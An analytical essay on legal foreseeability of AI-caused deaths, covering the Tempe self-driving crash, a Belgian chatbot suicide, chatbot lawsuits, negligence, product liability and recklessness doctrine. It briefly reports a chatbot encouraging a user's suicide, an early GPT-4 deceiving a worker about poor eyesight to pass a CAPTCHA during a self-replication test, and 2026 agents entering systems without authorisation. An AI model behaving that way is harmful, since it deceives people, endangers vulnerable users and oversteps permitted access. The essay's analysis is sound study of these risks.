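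Altman asked lawmakers for licensing in 2023 and lighter regulation in 2025, and in 2026 he supported a slowdown. He may have changed his mind less about the risk than about how to respond to it, or he may have adjusted what he said about both to suit his audience. Either way, a court would have little reason to treat his 2026 statements as better evidence of what he knew in 2023 than what he wrote in 2015 and what OpenAI wrote in 2023.

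## Deaths already caused and harms short of extinction

By the end of 2023, people had already died in incidents involving AI much simpler than the systems companies and governments were warning about. Experiments had also shown that AI systems could do part of what a killer would need. This evidence is more directly relevant than the extinction surveys to whether a developer could have foreseen a single death.

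### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and video to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

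The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, then at various points as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when doing so would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene instead. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

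The car killed her, but it is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the AI. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

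Uber had also removed some safeguards against mistakes by its software. The company switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests, and reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could check afterwards whether operators had been watching the road, but rarely did.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the crash. That rule might not keep the report out of a case about a different AI system. The findings had been public since 2019, so any developer could have learned from them.

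The crash shows that AI can kill, but not that it is more dangerous than human drivers. The NTSB told a Senate committee that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, mostly in crashes directly linked to human error, and that automated vehicles might greatly reduce such deaths.

### The Belgian chatbot case

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) that a man in his thirties with two young children had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Its journalists interviewed his widow for two hours and read the chat logs. The man had become obsessed with climate change and put all his hope in technology. The chatbot agreed with almost everything he wrote. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, it encouraged him, according to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023).

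His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he had occasionally seen thought the same, but neither could know what he would otherwise have done. He had been growing more anxious for about two years. A year before his death, long before he discovered Eliza, he went through a difficult period and his wife urged him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. La Libre mentioned no official finding on the cause of his death.

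The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of how much it influenced the man. *De Standaard*, another Belgian newspaper, tried the same technology and concluded that it could encourage suicide, according to *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, an online post that translates its article. This suggests that the replies were not an isolated case, but it doesn't show whether they caused the man's death.

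Chai Research, the American company behind the chatbot, had adapted a freely available language model. One of Chai's founders told the technology news site Motherboard that it would be wrong to blame the original model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. After the death, Chai added a feature that shows users a helpful message when they discuss something unsafe.

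Even without proof of causation, a company offering a companion chatbot would have found it hard to claim, from that spring on, that nobody had imagined such a death. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the case "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. American senators were still concerned in April 2025, when they asked Chai how it was protecting minors, in a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2025).

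An earlier suicide did lead to an official finding about much simpler AI. Molly Russell, a British girl, took her own life in 2017. Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining "Killer AI"*, report that a coroner's inquest found that the algorithms choosing content for her on Instagram and Pinterest had flooded her with content that romanticised self-harm and suicide.

### Human decisions between the system and the death

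Summers and Coronado propose judging whether an AI system is directly responsible for a death by counting the separate human decisions needed between the system's output and the harm. A self-driving car can hit someone without any such decision. They count one in Molly Russell's case, and at least two in an attack with an AI-designed poison, because somebody has to make the poison and somebody has to use it. The more severe the possible harm, the more human decisions they would require before clearing the system of responsibility.

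This is a proposal that courts do not apply. Oddly, it makes whether a system helped to cause a death depend on how many other people the system might have killed, which shouldn't matter. The count is still useful because it shows what greater capability would change. A system that could hire people, order supplies or run laboratory equipment would leave fewer points at which a person could refuse to continue.

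### Experiments with dangerous capabilities

In 2022, researchers published an experiment with an AI model that searches for new drugs. The model normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic. The researchers reversed that goal, and in under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that might work as chemical weapons.

The number refers to candidates generated by a computer, not to poisons that anyone had made and tested. Some might have been impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. The experiment was alarming mainly because the change was so small. A model that can predict which molecules are poisonous can be used to find them as well as to avoid them, so the researchers didn't have to build a weapons program.

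In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card describing the risks of GPT-4, a general-purpose model. It reported tests in which outside experts tried to get dangerous help from early versions. They found that GPT-4 could make some hard-to-find information relevant to weapons easier to obtain, but that access to the model was not enough on its own to produce a weapon. OpenAI trained the released version to refuse such requests.

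The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, also tested whether an early version of GPT-4 could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was ineffective in these preliminary tests, but it did get a person on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Summers and Coronado cite GPT-4 as an AI system that had recruited a human.

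A defendant could cite the self-copying result as evidence that GPT-4 was not a threat to human control. A plaintiff would reply that a company doesn't arrange such a test unless it thinks some current or future model might pass.

### What researchers expected short of extinction

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% thought substantial or extreme concern was deserved for a scenario in which AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. This scenario involves a specific way people might die, and the majority is much larger than any the survey found for a stated chance of extinction. Even more respondents said the same of two less deadly scenarios, the spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%).

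Like the opinion polls, the survey by Grace and colleagues does not show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely or because of how bad it would be. But someone who thought AI could never help with such a weapon would have had little reason to choose that answer. The 73% is therefore good evidence that most respondents thought this kind of misuse possible, but not that they expected it.

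The survey's low response rate matters less here than it did for the extinction questions. If the 1,345 people were typical of all respondents, most researchers would share this concern unless fewer than about 46% of those who did not take part felt it. That is 27 percentage points below the rate among participants. A gap of about nine points would be enough to undo the claim that most researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

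About 650 respondents also judged how likely at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have certain traits. Grace and colleagues report that 82.3% thought such systems were likely or very likely to find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% expected them to often behave in ways that surprise people.

Neither trait is necessarily dangerous. A chess program that wins with a move nobody had considered has found an unexpected way to achieve its goal. The wording "at least some" also made it easy to agree. The median respondent gave only one of the eleven traits, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. It is also the trait most closely tied to the fear that AI will escape human control.

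Surprises are harder to manage when nobody can find out why a system made a choice. Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. A developer who shared these expectations in 2023 could not have predicted specific surprises, but had good reason to test its systems and watch them closely.

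### From narrow AI to AGI

AGI could take over work that narrow systems already did in 2023. If driving software can kill a pedestrian, so can an AGI driving a car.

A more capable system could cause more deaths even if its error rate were lower. AGI might well have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle, but companies would also use it for more tasks, and for tasks where mistakes do more harm. Greater capability does not make misuse less dangerous either, since a better understanding of chemistry is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor.

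Of these dangers, weak oversight most clearly applies to AGI as well. The NTSB described the Uber operator's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. People find it harder to keep watching a system as it becomes more reliable. This weakens the argument that people can always switch AI off. The operator could have taken control at any time, and the software would not have prevented it, but she wasn't watching.

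Uber's software was also unfinished, and the NTSB noted that people should expect such software to fail, so the danger depended on the safeguards around it. A company testing an unfinished AGI would be in a similar position if its tests could affect people outside the laboratory, but it would have a better defence than Uber if it kept the system properly isolated.

The Belgian case may illustrate another problem that carries over, a badly chosen goal. Chai tuned its chatbot to be emotional and engaging, and the chatbot reinforced the beliefs of a man in distress. Nobody has shown that the tuning caused those replies, but the case fits Stuart Russell's warning about getting exactly what you ask for. Summers and Coronado give the simpler example of a self-driving car that ignores traffic laws because its programmer rewarded it for arriving early.

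These similarities show that AGI could kill someone, but lorries and ladders can also kill people. A defendant could accept that AGI could be deadly and argue that the right response is ordinary care, such as a second operator, better testing or a warning to users. That alone would not show that the company should have expected millions of deaths or stopped developing AGI.

The deaths recorded by 2023 are almost no evidence of whether an AI system would act against human control. Uber's software left the emergency to a human, as its designers intended. The chatbot Eliza wrote messages, and nobody reported that it resisted being switched off. More deaths of the same kind would strengthen the case for better brakes and safer chatbots, but would not make a machine takeover more likely. In 2023, the fear of losing control was based mainly on theoretical arguments, and the best-known test of a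 leading model had found it ineffective at surviving on its own.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. These incidents were much closer to a loss of control than anything in the Tempe or Belgian cases, but they are not evidence of what anyone knew in 2023.

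## Foreseeability in civil law and the weight of expert agreement

If an AI system kills someone in the United States, the victim's family can sue its developer for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. They must prove that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused an injury. They must also prove proximate cause, meaning that the breach and injury were linked closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. American courts consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026).

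A negligence claim requires an injury, so nobody could have won damages in 2023 merely because a company was taking a risk with AGI. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so negligence law matters mostly for deaths on a smaller scale.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. The dissenting judges thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, as part of proximate cause.

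Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Most American state courts still do, and those in New York look closely at the facts of each case. A suit over an unfamiliar kind of AI accident might therefore end before trial in New York but reach a jury in Arizona.

If there was a duty, a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. Jurors consider how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it might have been, and what precautions were possible. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

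To decide proximate cause, jurors ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A developer who could foresee that its model might help a poisoner need not have foreseen which poison or which victim. But a claim may still fail if the injury came about through a very unexpected chain of events or happened to someone far outside the foreseeable danger.

Lawyers on each side will therefore describe the same death differently. The plaintiff's lawyer might say that an AI system helped a criminal kill someone, which many people had predicted by 2023. The developer's lawyer might list every step the criminal took to get round the safeguards, a sequence that probably nobody had predicted. Judges have some freedom to choose between these descriptions. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) call foreseeability "somewhat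 nebulous and pliable", and note that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

### A small chance of many deaths

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

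Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 0.1. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the expected loss would be $1 million. A developer who left out a $200,000 safeguard that halved the chance would be negligent, because the safeguard would have prevented an expected loss of $500,000. A $5 million safeguard with the same effect would not be worth its price.

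Jurors seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but it shows that experts need to agree only on whether the risk is high enough to justify a precaution. In the example, the $200,000 safeguard is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 25,000, and a cheaper safeguard would have a lower threshold. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the safeguard is worth buying on either estimate. It would not be worth buying on a third expert's estimate of one in a million.

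For this calculation, a court would need the extra risk from one company's conduct, which the AI Impacts survey did not measure. Its 5% median covers all future AI advances, by every developer, over an unlimited period.

The method is also hard to apply to extinction. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, or $8 trillion at the same value per death. That could justify almost any precaution, including never building the system. The result would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure, so a court would have good reason to ask for strong evidence before relying on it.

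Some scholars reject such calculations for bodily harm. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that people should avoid physically harming others as far as they reasonably can, even when a cost-benefit analysis would require less.

A risk can be foreseeable even if it is tiny. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a company sold polio vaccine without warning that about one person in a million would catch polio from it. The company argued that such a small risk was not unreasonable. The court rejected this purely statistical approach and held that the company should have warned people, because a risk of death or major disability might affect their choice about taking the vaccine. It accepted that some risks are too trifling, compared with the benefits, to need a warning.

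The case helps a plaintiff less than it seems to, because the one-in-a-million figure was a statistical estimate for a product already in use, while an estimate for AGI in 2023 was a judgement about something nobody had built. A warning is also a small burden, and the court did not say that a one-in-a-million risk obliged the company to stop selling the vaccine.

### What a manufacturer should know

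The law expects manufacturers to know more than ordinary people. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973, text on Justia), a federal appeals court held asbestos companies to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". Clarence Borel had installed insulation since the 1930s. After learning in 1969 that he had asbestosis, a lung disease, he sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him.

The court rejected the companies' argument that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. One expert testified that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects on people had appeared before 1935. The companies' own expert agreed that specialists in the 1930s commonly knew that inhaling asbestos dust caused asbestosis. A 1945 study that the companies cited in their defence also warned about high concentrations of dust.

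The court added that a manufacturer must test its products, and that the more dangerous a product might be, the more research its maker must do. A manufacturer may not simply wait for others to warn of a danger. None of the companies had tested how their products affected insulation workers, so the jury was entitled to find the danger foreseeable.

By this standard, an AI developer in 2023 could not have defended itself by saying that its managers had never read the research on AI safety. It would also have had to show that its testing was in proportion to the danger. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons or copy itself. Those tests would have helped OpenAI meet the standard, but they would also have proved that it had thought of those dangers.

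The verdict also shows how loosely juries apply these ideas. The jury found that two of the companies were not negligent in failing to warn of the danger, but that their products were unreasonably dangerous because of the same failure. The appeals court called the inconsistency puzzling but let the verdict stand.

*Borel* was a product liability case, and it was unclear in 2023 whether an AI model counted as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American courts had rarely decided whether software was a product, and that it usually seemed not to be one unless it was part of a physical object. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also identifies problems in applying product liability to models that a company uses only internally or releases for anyone to download. Product liability might therefore not cover an AGI that killed people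 before its developer sold it to anyone, though negligence law would still apply.

### The European defence

European law addresses knowledge more explicitly. Under a 1985 directive on product liability, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, or the state-of-the-art defence.

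The European Commission sued the United Kingdom for making the defence too easy. British law referred to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The Commission argued that this excused any manufacturer who followed the normal practice of its industry. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the judges dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law that way, but they explained how to read the defence:

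- The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any field, not just what is usual in the manufacturer's industry.
- It does not matter what the particular manufacturer knew. The law presumes that it was informed.
- The knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

The judges left national courts to work out what "accessible" meant. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had contrasted an American university study in an international English-language journal with similar research in a Chinese-language journal that did not circulate outside Manchuria. According to Mondaq's *hepatitis c judgment*, an English judge later read the Manchurian example as meaning unpublished research. On that reading, almost all published research is accessible.

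*A and Others v National Blood Authority and Another* (2001) concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but could not tell which. The judge still held them liable, because the defence covers only unknown defects, not known defects that a manufacturer cannot find in a particular item. A developer that knew its models sometimes gave lethal advice, but could not predict in which conversations, would be in much the same position as the blood suppliers.

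The European Union has since replaced the directive with Directive 2024/2853, partly because developments such as AI had made it unclear what counted as a product. The new directive expressly covers software. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force in December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so it does not cover a model released in 2023 and left unchanged.

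The new directive keeps the defence but extends the period it covers. The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect when the product reached the market or at any time while the manufacturer still controlled it. Developers often control and update their models for years after release. A company could not rely on ignorance at launch if researchers described the defect six months later and the company was still running the model.

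### When a minority has warned of the danger

If most experts had dismissed the danger of AGI in 2023, an accessible warning from a minority might still have been enough to make it foreseeable. The 1997 judgment did not settle this point, but the Advocate General had argued that the state of knowledge is the most advanced research, not the majority opinion, and that even one isolated opinion that a product may be dangerous makes the risk foreseeable to the manufacturer. The judges adopted his emphasis on the most advanced knowledge but did not repeat his remark about isolated opinions.

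On the Advocate General's view, a European developer could hardly have argued after May 2023 that AI dangers were unforeseeable. Hinton and Bengio's warning about extinction appeared in English and in newspapers around the world, which made it far more accessible than a journal article.

But the defence concerns knowledge of a defect in a particular product. The May statement set out a global priority and did not describe a defect in any model. A developer could fairly argue that a general prediction about future AI did not enable anyone to discover a defect in GPT-4. OpenAI's own tests of what the model could and could not do are more relevant.

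American courts do not require a fixed number of experts to agree. In *Ferebee v. Chevron Chemical* (1984), a farm worker had died of lung disease after handling the weedkiller paraquat. His doctors blamed long-term exposure through the skin, but Chevron objected that science had not established that such exposure could cause the disease. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict for his family, holding that a jury could rely on qualified experts without waiting for scientific certainty. The Supreme Court later told judges to screen experts more strictly, so a plaintiff might find a similar case harder to win today.

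An expert developer in 2023 would at least have known that experts disagreed, which gave it a reason to investigate even if it rejected the more worried side's estimate. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs little compared with training one, so a respected minority's warning could be enough to make testing reasonable. Halting development would have cost far more, so a court would probably have wanted wider agreement or stronger evidence before finding a company negligent for continuing.

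### Asbestos, climate change and AI

The judges in *Borel* dated foreseeability by when scientists had described the danger. A German court applied similar reasoning to climate change in May 2025. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, had sued the energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial lake. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter of greenhouse gases could in principle be liable to someone on another continent. It also thought that such companies could have foreseen the harm from the 1960s onward, decades before most governments acted.

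Lliuya still lost, because the evidence put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1%, and the judges considered that too low for his claim. American judges had required a warning about a vaccine risk ten thousand times smaller. The probability a court requires depends on the legal claim as well as on the danger, which partly explains the difference. Lliuya was using German property law to ask RWE to pay for protection against a future flood, whereas the vaccine plaintiff had already become ill and said that nobody had warned him.

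A plaintiff could use both the asbestos and climate change cases to argue that companies should heed early scientific warnings. But the scientists who warned about asbestos had examined sick workers, and those who warned about climate change knew how carbon dioxide traps heat and had been measuring its rise in the atmosphere since 1958. In 2023, there was no AGI to study, the fear of losing control rested mainly on theory, and most estimates of the risk came from asking people what they believed.

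A history of famous court cases also makes early warnings look more reliable than they are, because courts rarely study warnings about products that proved harmless. They study the early literature on asbestos, for example, because asbestos turned out to be deadly.

The comparison is stronger for misuse and accidents because experts could examine the drug-discovery experiment and the Tempe crash, and the mechanism in each was known. Both, however, involved systems much simpler than AGI.

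### Suits over chatbot deaths

American courts began to apply these rules to general-purpose AI in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become dependent on Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. In Florida, a company owes a duty of care when its conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk".

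The judge also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in the chatbot's messages. Abungu cites the ruling as a sign that courts are becoming more open to treating AI systems as products.

The ruling did not establish that the death was foreseeable, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so a jury never decided the question.

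Ramakrishnan lists three further suits that families filed in the second half of 2025: one against Character Technologies in Colorado and two against OpenAI in California, *Raine* and *Shamblin*. Plaintiffs in such cases can cite the March 2023 newspaper reports of the Belgian chatbot user's suicide. That case involved an adult and a different company, but the general type of harm was the same.

The chatbot suits are a better guide to a case over one death than to a case over AGI. The plaintiffs allege that companies released a product that encouraged or failed to protect a vulnerable person. Jurors can understand that claim without a theory of superintelligence, and the plaintiffs do not need to show that a chatbot had its own goals or could escape its makers' control.

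### The dispute over liability for AI

Legal scholars disagree about whether ordinary negligence law is suited to AI systems that surprise their developers. Yavar Bathaee, one of the scholars Abungu discusses, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI system will do if its own developers cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that developers who cannot predict the harms cannot know which precautions would prevent them.

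Abungu replies that developers choose this unpredictability. They could use simpler methods whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, but prefer large neural networks because they perform better. They also choose to let systems act without supervision. He thinks a company should not escape liability by pointing to uncertainty it created for commercial reasons.

A company that builds a general-purpose assistant has chosen a less predictable system than a decision tree, even if, as a critic could object, nobody can build such an assistant from a decision tree. That choice does not show that any specific injury was foreseeable, but a company that knows its product will sometimes behave unexpectedly can foresee the need for supervision and testing.

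For states that examine foreseeability closely at the duty stage, Abungu recommends that judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human intentions. His example is an AI agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly delays a heart patient's surgery, and the patient dies. Today the developer might persuade a judge that nobody could have foreseen that particular error. Under Abungu's rule the case would go to a jury, which could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

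Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that making people pay for unforeseeable injuries is unfair and will not make them more careful, since nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that jurors would still consider foreseeability when they assess breach and proximate cause, so his proposal mainly moves the decision from judges to jurors. The proposal is a recommendation for future courts, not evidence of what American law required in 2023.

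Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow even if courts apply it generously. If a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI company followed standard safety procedures, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting or keeping a tiger.

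Foreseeability would still matter under strict liability. Weil says the company would pay for foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. Expert agreement might matter more than in a negligence case, because the plaintiff would first have to convince a judge that developing advanced AI is abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and how common it is. They think advanced AI could conceivably qualify but note that courts are reluctant to add to the activities they treat as abnormally dangerous. In 2023, a defendant could have responded that many researchers expected AI to do more good than harm.

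Some disasters are too big for any company to pay for, so Weil also proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage. If 500 smaller accidents occur for every catastrophe, courts could charge $10 billion for each accident and make the company bear the full expected cost. If only ten occur, courts can charge at most $100 billion, or 2% of the damage. Weil concedes that the method fails if few smaller accidents occur before a disaster. He also accepts that liability gives companies too little reason to fund safety research that benefits everyone.

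Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the main basis for suits over general-purpose AI models because he thinks it takes better account of the large benefits these models bring to people other than their developers. He would expand negligence law, for example by letting a jury hear a case without further proof that the developer was careless if the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong for a person to do.

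But Ramakrishnan considers liability inadequate on its own and sometimes counterproductive. The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating dangers and publishing warnings. Society depends heavily on AI companies to find these dangers, because they know their systems best. He therefore calls for government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are looking for dangers and reducing them before anyone is hurt.

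Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that waiting for a catastrophe and then suing would not work. They differ more on what courts should do about smaller harms. This dispute makes little practical difference for a death in 2023, since negligence was the claim most clearly available.

### Getting expert opinion into court

A survey of AI researchers could show that a danger was foreseeable, but only if the judge let the jury hear about it. The survey is hearsay if a plaintiff offers it to prove that AI is dangerous. A plaintiff can more easily use it to prove what the respondents believed, because American courts make an exception for statements about the speaker's current state of mind. A published survey can also show that a company had received a warning. Judges do not treat that use as hearsay, because it does not depend on the warning being correct.

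AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024, too late to serve as a warning in 2023, though they still show what researchers believed that October. The results of its 2016 and 2022 surveys were already public by then.

Survey evidence usually reaches a jury through an expert witness. Under Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, experts may base their opinions on material that would be inadmissible on its own if specialists in their field would reasonably rely on it. Opposing lawyers can then question the survey's design. For the AI Impacts survey, they would probably ask about the 15% response rate, the choice of conferences and the effect of wording on the answers.

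Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have considered whether the expert's theory or method is testable, has been peer reviewed, and is generally accepted in the field, and how often it produces errors.

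A witness who told a jury that AGI had a 5% chance of causing extinction would struggle to answer most of these questions. Nobody knows the error rate of such forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Testimony about how many researchers held a given opinion would be easier to defend, because survey methods have known strengths and weaknesses. An expert could also describe tests of a particular model without estimating the probability of extinction.

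In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to exclude experts who blamed industrial chemicals for an electrician's lung cancer. The studies they cited, some of them on mice, were too far removed from their conclusions. A defendant would cite that case against a witness who concluded from a chatbot's mistakes that AI could end humanity. In *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush*, an essay about the case, Susan Haack finds some truth both in the complaint that lawyers win cases with "junk science" and in the complaint that companies use the rules to avoid paying for dangerous products.

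Haack also recalls Learned Hand's old objection that the role of an expert witness is anomalous when each side presents its own. In a case about AGI, one side might call Bengio and the other LeCun. Jurors would see a distinguished scientist on each side and might conclude that the field was evenly divided, even if it was not. A survey is one of the few ways to correct that impression, even if its response rate is low.

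## Recklessness, endangerment and the necessity defence

A developer is negligent if it fails to notice a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed, and reckless if it notices the danger and carries on. In many American states, recklessness can be a crime even if nobody gets hurt. For example, a driver who races along a crowded pavement endangers people even if he hits no one. Prosecutors could therefore in principle charge an AI company before its systems killed anyone, whereas a negligence suit requires an injury.

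### What recklessness means

The usual definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many states have copied parts of it. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly when he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Ignoring the risk must also be "a gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation. Under section 211.2, anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury" commits a misdemeanour.

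The Code sets no percentage for a "substantial" risk. In *People v. Hall* (2000), Colorado's Supreme Court considered the case of a skier who had lost control at high speed and killed another man. A lower court had dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter because skiing too fast was unlikely to kill anyone. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a risk can be substantial even when the harm is less likely than not, and that the severity of the harm counts as well as its probability.

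A large risk can also be justified. The Code's official commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, because the patient has no safer chance of survival.

In criminal law, the jury decides whether a risk was substantial, and expert opinion is part of the evidence. As in civil law, no fixed share of experts has to agree before an activity counts as dangerous to human life.

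### Whether a federal law applies

The United States has no general federal crime of reckless endangerment. Congress has made endangerment a crime only in particular fields. For example, a company commits a federal crime if it illegally handles hazardous waste knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger of death. No comparable statute covered the training of AI models in 2023.

The federal definition of domestic terrorism covers "acts dangerous to human life" only if they already break a federal or state criminal law, so it does not make otherwise lawful AI development illegal, even if the result could kill everyone. The acts must also appear intended to intimidate or coerce a population, to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to affect its conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. A company that builds AGI for profit and means no harm does not fit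 that description. The definition also does not create an offence of its own.

Keeping quiet about the danger would not generally be a federal crime either, although lying to investors to get their money can be fraud. A cover-up would matter more as evidence that the staff knew about the danger.

Developing AGI that might kill people was therefore almost certainly not a federal crime in 2023, though some campaigners want to make it one. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI called on governments to ban the creation of superintelligence as they ban private nuclear bombs.

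State laws on endangerment vary. In New York, recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury is a misdemeanour, and creating a grave risk of death with "depraved indifference to human life" is a felony. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general endangerment offence, only laws against particular kinds, such as endangering a child. A prosecutor in another state would have to show that its courts had jurisdiction over what a company did in San Francisco.

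### The elements and the evidence of 2023

Consensus matters less for proving the awareness that recklessness requires than for proving negligence, because a prosecutor must show what the defendant actually believed. An executive who thought AGI might kill people is more exposed to a charge of recklessness than one who sincerely thought it harmless, even if most researchers considered the danger absurd. Someone who honestly but unreasonably dismisses a danger may be negligent, but is not reckless.

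To convict a company under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would generally have to show that its board or a senior manager committed the offence or recklessly tolerated it. OpenAI and Anthropic had published warnings, and their chief executives had signed the statement on extinction, so general awareness of the risk would be easy to prove. It would be harder to prove at Meta, whose chief AI scientist had publicly ridiculed the fear. Jurors don't have to believe an executive who denies being aware of the risk, and they would have found a denial less credible if nearly every expert had been alarmed. But in 2023 a Meta executive could plausibly have said that he trusted the company's chief AI scientist.

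Even in a case involving OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk from the particular model at issue. Someone can believe that a future superintelligence could cause extinction without believing that the next model endangers people. Altman's reassurance to the Senate about OpenAI's next model would help the defence.

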